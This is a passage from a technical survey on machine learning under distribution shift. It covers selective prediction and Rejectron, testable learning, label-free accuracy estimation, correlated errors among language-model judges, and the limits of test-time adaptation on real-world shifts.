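Rejectron relies on a program that finds the best-fitting rule, and for many simple classes of rules, no fast program is likely to exist. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, credit *Tolerant Algorithms* with the first efficient PQ learners. These learners assume that the training inputs follow a simple known distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction.

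Chandrasekaran and colleagues extend this to more classes, including rules of the form "positive if A and B, or if C and not D", with any number of such clauses. The exponent in the earlier algorithm's running time grew roughly with the square root of the number of clauses, while the new one grows only with the square of the logarithm of that number. Their method takes the inputs that h classifies as positive and looks for a polynomial whose values are much larger on the test inputs than on the training inputs. It refuses the inputs where the polynomial is largest, does the same for the inputs that h classifies as negative, and repeats. Each step removes a larger share of the test inputs than of the training inputs.

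Other systems take a series of actions, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) considers a learner that imitates an expert and can choose to stop. For example, a carmaker may have full recordings of expert driving in one city, including the steering, but only dashcam footage from another. The learner should rarely stop in the first city, and in the second it should do about as well as the expert until it stops.

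The SeqRejectron algorithm drives using one policy that fits the recordings. At each moment, it compares this policy with a small set of others that also fit, called validators, and stops as soon as any validator would act differently. Applying Rejectron separately at each moment would also work, but the number of recordings it needs grows with the square of the number of moments, which is a factor of a million for a trip with 1,000 steering decisions.

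A small set of validators is enough because of symmetry. If we draw 100 validators and one more policy at random from the same collection, the chance that the extra policy is the first to disagree with the car's policy is at most 1 in 101. Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to extend this to every policy that fits the recordings, including the expert's. The car will therefore usually stop by the time the expert would first have acted differently.

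### When every candidate rule is wrong

Disagreement is a useful warning only if the correct rule is among the rules the learner compares. Khosravani (2026) acknowledges this limit in *Selective Prediction from Agreement*. His method labels an image in a fixed pool only if every permitted rule gives it the same label. A neural network first turns each image into a point in space, and a permitted rule's scores must change gradually from one point to the next. A labelled image therefore fixes the labels of the images close enough to it.

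The method certifies that the permitted rules agree, but not that they are right. If the network represents a harmless mole and an early melanoma as almost the same point, every permitted rule gives them the same label. The method would then label both instead of refusing, and one of the labels would be wrong.

Rejectron has the same weakness. If the law on explicit images changes after training, the correct rule no longer fits the old labels, so Rejectron can't use that rule as a rival. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that this kind of change, called concept shift, doesn't happen.

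Guarantees weaken even when the best rule in the class makes few errors. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if this rule errs on 0.1% of training inputs, no learner can guarantee a total of errors and refusals below about 1.1% for every problem. If the rule also errs on 0.1% of deployment inputs and the learner may refuse at most 5% of ordinary inputs, Chandrasekaran and colleagues' upper bound on the deployment error rate is at least 4.1%.

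Many practical methods don't compare rules this way. Some score each input by its distance from the training data, assuming that distant inputs are more likely to cause errors. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) notes that few studies have tested abstention under distribution shift, and that most of those examined changes in meaning, such as new classes, rather than covariate shift. It tests scores based on likelihood ratios, which compare how probable an observation is under two hypotheses, and reports better results than earlier methods on image and language benchmarks. These results are encouraging for the shifts it tested, but they don't guarantee success under arbitrary shifts.

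### Clusters and isolated failures

Rejectron works well for the scanner that was very rare in training but produces one in 20 of the new hospital's scans. If the model misreads all of these, its answers differ from the correct rule's on about 5% of the hospital's scans. With ε set to 1%, Rejectron can't stop until it has refused at least four fifths of that scanner's scans. It needs no labels from the hospital, and the radiologists can read the refused scans themselves.

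A group of patients whom the training data underrepresent can form such a cluster too. Refusing them may be better than misdiagnosing them, but it still gives them worse service. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss software that classifies faces by gender and makes far more errors on dark-skinned people. In such cases, they advise against PQ learning and recommend collecting more diverse data or not using machine learning at all.

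Rejectron gives little protection to patients with the unusual anatomy. They make up one in a million patients at both hospitals, so an ε of 1% allows the model to fail on all of them. Lowering ε to one in a million while refusing at most 5% of ordinary scans would take about 2.6 billion labelled scans, even for a class with a VC dimension of two. Rejectron may still happen to refuse such a patient's scan if it falls in a region where a rival classifier disagrees with the model on many other scans.

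The algorithm is sure to stop a spammer's repeated image only when the batch contains enough copies. In a batch of 10,000 posts with ε at 1%, up to 100 copies can get through. If there are 101 identical copies, the algorithm has to refuse them all, because it treats identical inputs alike and can't leave more than 100 errors. This protection is inadequate if even one viewing does serious harm.

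## Can unlabelled inputs show how often a model is wrong?

Developers can use unlabelled inputs to estimate how often a model is wrong if its mistakes in deployment resemble its mistakes in testing. On many benchmarks, these estimates are within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. They can be far too optimistic when a model is confidently wrong about a new kind of input, and they are too imprecise to detect rare failures.

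### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

Rejectron refuses individual inputs, but a developer may want a single decision about whether to use a model at a new site at all. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, formalise this as TDS learning. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It either rejects the whole set of inputs or accepts it and produces a classifier. It has to meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

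- Soundness: if the learner accepts, the classifier's error rate on Q is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the inputs have the same distribution in P and Q, the learner accepts.

Completeness, like the limit on refusals in PQ learning, rules out a learner that always rejects. TDS learning is no harder than PQ learning, because any PQ learner can be turned into a TDS learner. Klivans and colleagues found fast algorithms for several classes of rules that previously had none without strong assumptions about Q.

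### A test that compares moments

One test compares moments, which are averages of products of the input's features. Suppose a laboratory takes 100 independent measurements from each patient, each scaled to follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A patient is ill if some weighted combination of the measurements exceeds a threshold, but nobody knows the weights or the threshold. All 10,000 labelled patients are healthy, so the learner's natural rule is to call everyone healthy.

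By the rule of three, at most about 3 in 10,000 patients from this source are ill. On a bell curve, the limit is then at least 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. A new hospital could still have many patients beyond that limit. The learner can't count them because it hasn't identified which combination matters.

The learner can, however, compute the average of every product of up to four measurements among the new patients. If all of these match the training values, then any combination z with a standard deviation of 1 has an average z⁴ of about 3, as on a bell curve. Each ill patient adds at least 3.4⁴, or about 134, to the sum of z⁴ over the new patients. So at most 3/134 of them, or about 2.2%, can be ill, and the learner accepts with 2.2% as its error limit. If any of the averages clearly differs from its training value, the learner rejects.

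Using products of up to eight measurements would lower the limit to about 0.6%, but the learner would have to compare about 350 billion averages instead of 4.6 million.

When the training data contain both classes, the learner fits a polynomial p to the labels, written as +1 and −1, and classifies each input by the sign of p. A wrong answer means that p differs from the correct label by at least 1, so the error rate is at most the average squared difference between them. Suppose for a moment that this difference has the simple form a + bx. Its average square is

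a² + 2ab·(average of x) + b²·(average of x²),

which is the same in deployment as in training if the two averages match. The same holds for polynomials of higher degree, with more moments.

The correct rule jumps from −1 to +1, so it is not a polynomial. The proof therefore uses two polynomials, one never above the rule and the other never below it, whose average squared difference is small on the training inputs. Because the moments match, that difference is also small on the deployment inputs, whatever else has changed about them.

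### What the certificate assumes

The test assumes nothing about the deployment inputs, but a great deal about the training inputs. In the laboratory example, the step from "3 in 10,000" to "3.4 standard deviations" relied on the bell curve. Klivans and colleagues' algorithms require training inputs of these kinds:

| Class of rules | Training inputs |
|---|---|
| Flat boundary through the centre of the data | any log-concave distribution (a single-peaked family that includes the bell curve), suitably scaled |
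| Any flat boundary, or several combined | standard bell curves or independent random bits |
| Decision trees and shallow logical formulas | independent random bits |

For some other classes, any test needs too many examples to be practical. One such class is monotone rules, in which changing an answer from "no" to "yes" never changes the verdict from positive to negative. When the number d of yes/no questions is large, a TDS learner needs at least 2^(0.04d) labelled or unlabelled examples even to certify an error of 10%. With 1,000 questions, that is about a trillion examples.

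The certificate also requires some rule in the class to do well on both distributions. If the inputs stay the same but every label is reversed, the learner must still accept because of completeness, even though a previously perfect classifier now gets every label wrong. When no rule is perfect on both distributions, the moment test guarantees an error of at most 32λ + ε, where λ is again the lowest combined error of any rule. A λ of 1% allows an error of more than 32%, and the developer can't measure λ without deployment labels.

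Completeness is a weak guarantee in practice, because it only covers deployments with no shift. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that the prompts people send to language models change significantly over time, between groups of users and between places. A learner could reject every deployment with such shifts and still satisfy the definition. Some tests accept more than the definition requires. For example, the test for boundaries through the centre can accept any suitably scaled log-concave distribution, even if it differs from the training distribution.

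*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework to neural networks that predict a number. Comparing all the relevant moments would take too long, so the method builds a smaller set of features from a sample of training and deployment inputs. It then checks on fresh samples that every combination of these features has nearly the same average square on training inputs as on deployment inputs.

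This version needs milder assumptions. The training inputs can be bounded, as long as rare extreme values don't dominate their higher moments, or they can have tails that shrink faster than exponentially. But the correct answers must also have limited extremes, even in deployment. If one input in a million had a correct answer in the billions, the average squared error could be enormous, and a sample of the inputs would show no sign of it.

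The algorithm runs in polynomial time for networks with bounded inputs and one hidden layer of a standard type. For more general networks, the bound on its running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the first layer, so the method offers no practical certificate for a language model.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Practical methods estimate the accuracy directly, without a certificate, but the two-worlds argument still applies to them. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without restrictions on the shift or the classifier, a developer can determine the accuracy only if the available information also determines the correct labels.

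Their own method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), assumes that if the share of inputs below a certain confidence level equals the error rate on validation data, it will also do so on new data. Suppose a model misreads 80 of 1,000 labelled validation scans. The developer finds the confidence level that exactly 80 of the scans fall below, say 0.7. If 150 of 1,000 unlabelled scans at a new hospital fall below 0.7, ATC estimates an error rate of 15%. The 80 low-confidence validation scans don't have to be the ones the model misread, because only the totals have to match.

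Suppose the new hospital also has 50 patients with a disease that the model has never seen, and the model calls each of them healthy with a confidence of 0.99. ATC counts all 50 predictions as correct. If its estimate is right for the other patients, the true error rate is 20%, not 15%.

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and text benchmarks. Its estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on newly collected versions of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. With DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, the average error was 1.6 points on Amazon reviews from new users and 7.1 points on a test of toxic online comments.

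ATC did much worse when familiar classes contained unfamiliar subtypes, such as when a model trained on some breeds of dog is tested on others. Its average error on four such benchmarks ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points. The other methods had errors of 20 points or more.

### Agreement between models

A developer with several models can also measure how often they agree, which requires no labels. Earlier work had found that on many benchmarks, models' accuracies on familiar data and on shifted data fall almost exactly on a line when plotted against each other. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that when this happens, the agreement rates of pairs of neural networks fall on nearly the same line.

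The relationship is linear after a transformation Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) = a·Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b.

The developer estimates a and b from the agreement rates. For CIFAR-10.1, a recreated test set of small photographs, the estimates were a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. A model with 95% accuracy on the original test has Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645, so the formula gives 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 88.6% on CIFAR-10.1. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

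They compared a refined version of this method with ATC, using at least 150 models for most of the shifts. These are some of the average errors, in percentage points:

| Shift | ATC | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2, another recreated test set | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| ImageNetV2, recreated ImageNet photographs | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Satellite images | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 11.9 | 5.5 |
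| Wildlife cameras in new places | 12.1 | 5.0 |

In the last two rows, the agreement rates didn't fall on a line. A developer can see this without labels and knows to distrust the estimate, which is an advantage over ATC. But the method relies on an observed pattern that has no general proof, and the two lines matched only for neural networks, not for simpler models such as random forests.

### Bounds from disagreement

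A developer deciding whether to deploy a model may prefer a pessimistic estimate of its error. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) obtains one by training a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the model on training inputs and disagree with it as often as possible on deployment inputs. This resembles Rejectron's search for a rival, but it gives a limit on the model's error over the whole deployment distribution.

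Suppose the model errs on 5% of validation inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of validation inputs and 17% of deployment inputs. If the critic were always right, the model's error rate would be 15 points higher on deployment inputs than on validation inputs. The bound on the deployment error rate is therefore 5% + 15% = 20%, plus an allowance for sampling error. It holds as long as the true labels don't give a larger increase than the critic's labels do. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is usually safe to assume, because true labels aren't chosen to make a particular model fail.

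Across 11 image benchmarks, the tighter version of the bound was at least as high as the true error for 98.9% of the shifts tested, compared with only 30% for ATC's estimate. When ATC's estimate was too low, it was 8.4 percentage points below the true error on average. The earlier estimators also underestimated error by more as the true error grew. However, the bound was typically 15 points away from the true error, compared with 6.7 for ATC.

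The bound was less reliable for models trained to make training and deployment inputs indistinguishable, holding for only 75% of shifts. Such training removes the differences that a critic would use to disagree with the model.

### Later tests and language models

ATC's threshold is still in use. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) applies it to the combined predictions of two models. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares it with other methods on medical images, including test sets that contain only the two rarest classes.

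A developer can measure agreement with only one language model by asking it the same question several times and comparing its answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses this agreement to estimate how likely an answer is to be right. When the calibration and test questions were in different languages, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8 percentage points, compared with 14 for confidence based on the model's own word probabilities. The method's formal guarantee does not cover such differences between calibration and test questions.

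Developers also use language models to judge other models' answers. If they know the judge's error rates, they can work out a model's true accuracy from the share of answers the judge approves, just as the share of flagged patients revealed how common influenza was. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found in simulations that this correction stays unbiased when the true accuracy changes, while most alternatives do not. The correction still requires labelled answers to measure the judge's error rates, and those rates must stay the same in deployment.

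Sometimes the text omits a fact that determines the right answer. Whether someone may ride an electric scooter on the pavement depends on the country, which the question may not mention. If a chatbot's users move from one country to another, its accuracy can fall while the questions look the same. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that such hidden variables can distort estimates of performance, and proposes a bound that accounts for them without requiring deployment labels.

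### Mistakes that every model shares

Suppose three models, all trained on lung scans from before 2019, classify 1,000 scans from a new hospital. They disagree about 30 scans and all label 50 COVID-19 patients as healthy. Their predictions would be the same if those 50 patients were healthy, so no calculation based on agreement can show whether the 50 labels are wrong, even if the developer adds more models that make the same mistake.

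Agreement between models would be strong evidence that they are right if their errors were independent. Three models that each err on 5% of scans would then all be wrong on only one scan in 8,000. But language models' errors are correlated, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. If every pair had that correlation, averaging all ten would reduce random error only about as much as averaging three or four independent judges.

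Asking one model repeatedly doesn't solve the problem either. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), seven open-weight models each judged 250 items several times, and a model's repeated verdicts on the same item were strongly correlated. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), Zhang, Gondara and Novikova reworded financial questions and found that frontier models sometimes gave the same wrong answer to every version.

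Rosenfeld and Garg's critic is more likely to expose a shared mistake because it is trained to disagree with the model. It can give the COVID-19 scans a different label, which raises the bound, but only if the model's internal representation separates them from healthy scans.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted, labelled examples to identify shared errors where agreement fails. This works if the errors are fairly common, like those on scans from the scanner that produced one scan in 20.

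### One percentage point and one in a million

An uncertainty of one percentage point in a model's estimated error rate corresponds to 100,000 errors over 10 million scans. A failure that affects one scan in a million adds only ten errors, so the estimate is practically the same whether or not the failure exists.

Signals from inside a language model can be even coarser. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) found that a model's internal representations tend to be more spread out on sets of questions where it gets a larger share right. But in one test of three Llama models, the spread differed by no more than about one standard error between sets with 100% and 90% correct answers.

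More unlabelled inputs don't remove ATC's error, which comes mainly from its assumption about confidence. If the model makes no mistakes on 10,000 validation scans, the threshold lies below its lowest confidence on any of them. ATC then estimates an error rate of zero unless the model's confidence on some deployment scan falls below that threshold. Scans of the patients with the unusual anatomy would raise the estimate only if the model happened to be that unsure about them.

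In the methods with guarantees, the sampling error shrinks very slowly as the number of inputs grows. Rosenfeld and Garg's allowance for this error at 99% confidence is 3.4 percentage points with 10,000 inputs from each source, and reducing it to one in a million would require about 11.5 trillion from each. One of Klivans and colleagues' simplest algorithms needs a number of unlabelled inputs that grows with 1/ε². Ignoring constant factors, that is a trillion inputs when ε is one in a million.

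## Does adapting a model to unlabelled inputs work on real shifts?

Adapting a model to unlabelled deployment inputs often works well when the shift is a change in image quality, such as noise or blur. On shifts between real hospitals, regions or users, many methods have done no better than the unadapted model, and some have done much worse. Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on a small group falls to zero.

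### Recomputing normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which put each internal feature on a standard scale. A feature x becomes

x′ = γ·(x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned. In ordinary use, μ and σ come from the training data. The simplest kind of test-time adaptation replaces them with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of deployment inputs. It minimises no loss and leaves the learned weights alone.

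Suppose a feature averages 0 in scans of healthy patients and 4 in scans of ill ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Half the training patients are ill, so the training mean μ is 2, and the network classifies a patient as ill if the feature is above μ. A new scanner adds 3 to every value. With the old mean, the network would classify 84% of healthy patients as ill. The new batch has a mean of 5, which is midway between the two shifted groups, so recomputing μ restores the original accuracy.

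Now suppose the scanner is the same but 90% of the new hospital's patients are ill. The batch mean is 3.6, so the cut-off moves from 2 to 3.6 and the network misses 34% of ill patients instead of 2%. *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) describes a similar pattern in a model with four classes and in experiments on photographs. Inputs from the class that had become most common were the most likely to be misclassified as another class.

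Small batches cause a different problem, because their means are unreliable. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) therefore blends the two sources:

μ = (N·μ_train + n·μ_batch)/(N + n).

Here n is the batch size, and N is the number of deployment inputs the training mean counts for. If N is 16, a batch of 64 scans corrects 80% of the scanner's effect on average, while a single scan corrects 6%.

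### Minimising entropy

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, go a step further and train the network to be more confident. Their loss is the entropy of its predictions,

H = −Σ p_c·log p_c,

where p_c is the probability the network gives to class c. With two classes, a 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69, a 90/10 prediction 0.33, and a certain one zero. For each batch, Tent recomputes μ and σ, makes its predictions, and then adjusts γ and β in the direction that lowers the average entropy. These make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. The adjustment comes after the predictions, so it helps only with the next batch.

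The method relies on confident predictions being right more often than uncertain ones, which Wang and colleagues confirmed on corrupted photographs. But the loss doesn't use labels, so a confident wrong answer lowers it as much as a confident right one.

On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with artificial noise, blur and other damage, the unadapted network had an error rate of 40.8%. Recomputing the statistics reduced it to 17.3%, and Tent reduced it to 14.3%, so most of the gain came from the simpler step. On the larger ImageNet-C, the error rate was 49.9% with recomputed statistics and 44.0% with Tent.

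Results also depended on how good the model was initially. A network trained on photographs of house numbers misread 18.2% of handwritten digits, and one pass of Tent over the test images reduced this to 10.0%. A network trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of house numbers, and Tent raised this to 79.8%. A method that trained on the labelled and unlabelled images together misread 38.7% of them.

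### Training on an auxiliary task

A developer can also give the network a second task whose answers require no human labels. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, rotate each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and ask the network to predict the angle. The two tasks share the network's early layers and have separate final layers. During training, the network minimises the sum of two losses,

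ℓ_main(x, y) + ℓ_rotation(x).

When a deployment image arrives, the program rotates it, adjusts the shared layers in ten small steps to reduce ℓ_rotation, and then classifies the image. The standard version then discards the changes, while an online version takes one step per image and keeps them.

A small step of size η that reduces the rotation loss changes the main loss by about

−η·(∇ℓ_main · ∇ℓ_rotation),

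where each ∇ is a gradient, the direction in which that loss increases fastest. The step therefore helps if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple class of models. The developer can't check the condition on a deployment image, because computing ∇ℓ_main requires its label.

Sun and colleagues report results by class for video frames. The same network averaged 42.4% accuracy over seven classes without adaptation and 45.2% with the standard version of their method. Accuracy rose from 15.5% to 21.6% on dogs and from 66.7% to 77.8% on ships, but did not change on aeroplanes or cars. They explain that rotation prediction is a more meaningful task for dogs and ships than for aeroplanes.

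The online version also beat a related domain adaptation method on 13 of 15 kinds of image damage, although that method could use the whole unlabelled test set in advance. The researchers' explanation is that the domain adaptation method needs one representation that suits both the training and test distributions, while the online version can forget the training distribution.

### When self-training corrects errors

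Self-training treats the model's own predictions as correct labels. For each unlabelled input x, the model predicts a class ŷ, called a pseudo-label, and then minimises −log p(ŷ | x), often only on inputs where it is fairly confident. Because some pseudo-labels may be wrong, the model may learn its own mistakes.

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) proves that self-training can correct mistakes in pseudo-labels, the labels predicted by an earlier model, if the new model must also give similar inputs the same label. The main assumption, called expansion, is that any small part of a class has many neighbours in the rest of that class. Suppose 5% of a class has wrong pseudo-labels, and those inputs and their neighbours together make up 20% of the class. A consistent model that keeps the wrong labels contradicts the correct pseudo-labels of the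 other 15%, while one that corrects them contradicts only the wrong 5%, so the best-fitting consistent model corrects the mistakes.

Retraining on pseudo-labels fails when the model mislabels an entire group whose members resemble only one another, because no neighbour has a correct pseudo-label, so it strengthens the error. It also fails when mistakes outnumber correct labels in a neighbourhood. *The Rich Get Richer* (2021) describes how retraining further improves accuracy for groups of people the first model labels accurately, but can reduce it for groups it labels badly.

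### How a 2% group disappears

Self-training can harm a small group even if all its pseudo-labels are correct. Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients at a new hospital, 20 of whom are ill. It flags anyone whose estimated probability of illness is above 50%. It gives 880 healthy patients a probability of 12%, the other 100 healthy patients 60%, and the 20 ill patients 73%. It therefore flags 120 people and classifies 90% of patients correctly.

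To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose adaptation can change only a single offset added to every patient's log-odds of illness. The self-training loss is then lowest when the average predicted probability equals the share of patients the model has just flagged.

| | 880 healthy | 100 healthy | 20 ill | Flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 12% | 60% | 73% | 120 | 90% |
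| After round 1 | 7% | 46% | 60% | 20 | 100% |
| After round 2 | 0.9% | 9% | 15% | 0 | 98% |

In the first round, the average probability falls from 18% to 12%, which removes the 100 false alarms and leaves only the 20 ill patients flagged. But in the second round the average has to fall to 2%, and the many small probabilities among the healthy patients account for most of that average, so the offset drops far enough to put the ill patients below 50% too. In a third round, every pseudo-label would be "healthy", and nothing would raise the probabilities again.

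Comparing only the first and last accuracy would show a gain of eight percentage points, even though the model has gone from finding every ill patient to finding none. Its average confidence is now 98%, the same as its accuracy, so an estimate based on average confidence would not reveal the loss either. A more flexible network could raise the ill patients' probabilities while lowering the others, but it is not guaranteed to.

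### The WILDS comparison

Many early successes involved artificial corruptions, or shifts such as from photographs to sketches. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, tested whether these successes carry over to shifts that occur in real applications. They added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets and ran more than 600 experiments. They tuned every method on labelled data from places or users that appeared in neither the training set nor the test set.

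The table compares two forms of self-training with ordinary training. Pseudo-Label updates its pseudo-labels with every batch. Noisy Student trains one model, uses it to label the unlabelled data, and then trains a new model with those labels, using distorted versions of the images where possible. The last column shows ordinary training with true labels for the additional data. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

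| Task and measure | No unlabelled data | Pseudo-Label | Noisy Student | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours at a new hospital, accuracy | 82.0 | 67.7 | 86.7 | – |
| Land use from satellites, worst region | 34.8 | 33.7 | 37.8 | 58.7 |
| Animals at new cameras, average over species (F1) | 32.2 | 30.3 | 32.1 | 44.0 |
| Wheat heads in new fields, accuracy | 50.5 | 42.7 | 49.3 | – |
| Activity of new molecules, average precision | 28.3 | 19.7 | 27.5 | – |
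| Toxic comments, worst demographic group | 66.6 | 66.9 | – | 69.4 |
| Product reviews, 10th-percentile user | 54.2 | 52.3 | – | 56.4 |

Most methods did not beat ordinary training. The only clear improvements were on the tumour and satellite images, where Noisy Student and SwAV both helped. SwAV, which first trains the network on unlabelled images without pseudo-labels, reached 91.4% on the tumour images. All but one of the same implementations had improved results on photographs and sketches, so faulty code is unlikely to explain the failures.

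The tumour results also show why a developer can't rely on labelled data from the old hospitals to choose a method. At those hospitals, Pseudo-Label raised accuracy from 90.6% to 91.3%. At the new hospital, it reduced accuracy by 14 percentage points, though results varied by 7 or 8 points between training runs.

For several tasks, Sagawa and colleagues measured performance on the groups the model served worst, since an average can hide losses there. With unlabelled satellite images, Noisy Student gained 3 points in the worst region, while true labels would have added 24. For toxic comments and product reviews, even true labels added less than 3 points, so more data of the same kind, labelled or not, did little for the worst-served groups.

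### When class frequencies change

Unlike the WILDS comparison, *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) isolated the effect of changing class frequencies, by resampling the deployment inputs of 14 image, text and tabular datasets. The study covered 560 pairs of training and deployment distributions and more than 30,000 models trained with 13 adaptation methods.

Many of the methods beat an unadapted model when class frequencies changed little. When class frequencies changed severely, every method tested on images except Noisy Student tended to do worse than the unadapted model. The methods that did worse included Tent and recomputing the statistics, as expected from the example of the hospital where 90% of patients are ill.

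Two corrections recovered much of the loss. Before each round of training, the developer resamples the unlabelled inputs so that every pseudo-label is equally common. After training, the developer estimates the true class frequencies, as in label-shift correction, and adjusts the predictions to match. Together, the corrections often improved accuracy by 2 to 10 points when class frequencies changed severely, and changed it by less than half a point when frequencies stayed the same. With both corrections, Tent was often among the best methods under the most extreme changes. On text, though, no adaptation method did as well overall as the unadapted model with adjusted predictions.

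Resampling depends on the pseudo-labels being roughly right. In the screening example, giving the 20 flagged patients as much total weight as the other 980 before round 2 would keep all 20 above 50%, but it would also bring back the 100 false alarms. If the model had already labelled all 20 as healthy, resampling could not recover them.

### Choosing settings without labels

A developer without deployment labels has to choose each method's settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps, without being able to measure their effect on deployment accuracy. According to *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), final performance depends crucially on these two settings, and very simple methods can match sophisticated ones if they are tuned well. Garg and colleagues found that stopping training at the best moment, which can only be identified with deployment labels,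 would have added about 2 points of accuracy on images and 8 on tabular data.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, compared nine methods under the same conditions and found three problems. Good settings are very hard to choose, because each update depends on all the batches before it. How much a method helps depends heavily on the model it starts from. Even with the best settings, no method worked on every type of shift. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) compared ways of choosing settings without labels and found that methods could rank differently than they did with ideal settings. A published gain may therefore depend on settings chosen using labels that a developer would not have in deployment.

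### Collapse

Adaptation can also make a model useless. The entropy loss reaches its minimum when the network gives every input the same class with full confidence, and *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) shows networks drifting to that solution as their internal features stop depending on the image. The screening model collapses in the same way in its third round.

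Adaptation is more likely to fail when consecutive inputs are similar. Most experiments shuffle the test set, so each batch contains a mixture of classes, but a clinic might see only ill patients on Mondays. In the scanner example, the batch mean would then be 4 and the network would miss half of the ill patients. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports that adaptation can become unstable or harmful when several shifts are mixed, when batches are very small, or when class frequencies are unbalanced or change over time. *ADVMEM* (2025) built a test from video clips that each follow a single object, so that consecutive inputs are similar, and the performance of most methods dropped severely.

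A moderate class imbalance can change which method is best. *T-TIME* (2024) compared methods for reading brain signals on test data with two equally common classes. When the ratio changed to two to one, the method that had been best among those given the whole test set in advance became the worst of all.

Larger batches help up to a point. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) found that Tent's results on CIFAR-10-C changed a lot between batch sizes of 1 and 16 but much less between 16 and 128. These networks did not use batch normalisation, so removing the unreliable batch means is not enough to make single-image updates safe.

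Small errors accumulate over long runs, so *RDumb* (2023) proposed returning the model to its original weights at fixed intervals. *RDumb++* (2026) points out that a fixed schedule can discard useful adaptation too early or reset the model only after it has collapsed. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tested newer methods on long streams of images with gradually changing damage. Most failed or collapsed at the hardest level, including ranked entropy minimisation, which was designed to prevent collapse and did well at the easier levels. Fixed resets prevented collapse but made another method worse at the easier levels.

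### Newer models and benchmarks

Larger pretrained models have not removed these problems. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) used DINOv2, a network pretrained on 142 million images, on the tumour images and reports that the difference between hospitals persists. In *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025), CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions, did poorly on WILDS tasks without adaptation. Depending on model size, the paper's new method improved on an earlier one by 2.1 or 5.1 points on the animal images and by 0.3 or 3.1 points in the worst region of the satellite images.

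*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) also found this contrast between artificial and natural shifts. Methods that adjust normalisation layers were strong on corrupted images but less competitive on natural shifts. When class frequencies changed, existing methods for CLIP remained fairly stable but did not exploit the new frequencies.

Adaptation does help on some natural shifts. Turnbull, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts*, tested models on face datasets that had been collected and labelled differently from the ones used in training. Adaptation improved performance by up to 11.34%. Entropy methods such as Tent did best when the new images were clean, while other methods did best when the images were noisy or very different from the training set. A developer would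 therefore need to know the kind of shift before choosing a method.

Tests of adaptation have changed more slowly than the models they evaluate. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a review, criticises the field for still relying mainly on artificial corruptions. It adds that most evaluations cover no more than tens of shifts, while a system in long-term use may meet hundreds or thousands. *Test-Time Adaptation via Dual Distillation for Videos Under Severe Distribution Shifts* (2026) also criticises the reliance on artificial corruptions in video, where most of the few existing studies add synthetic noise. Good results on these tests are therefore weak evidence that adaptation will work in a hospital that uses a model for years.

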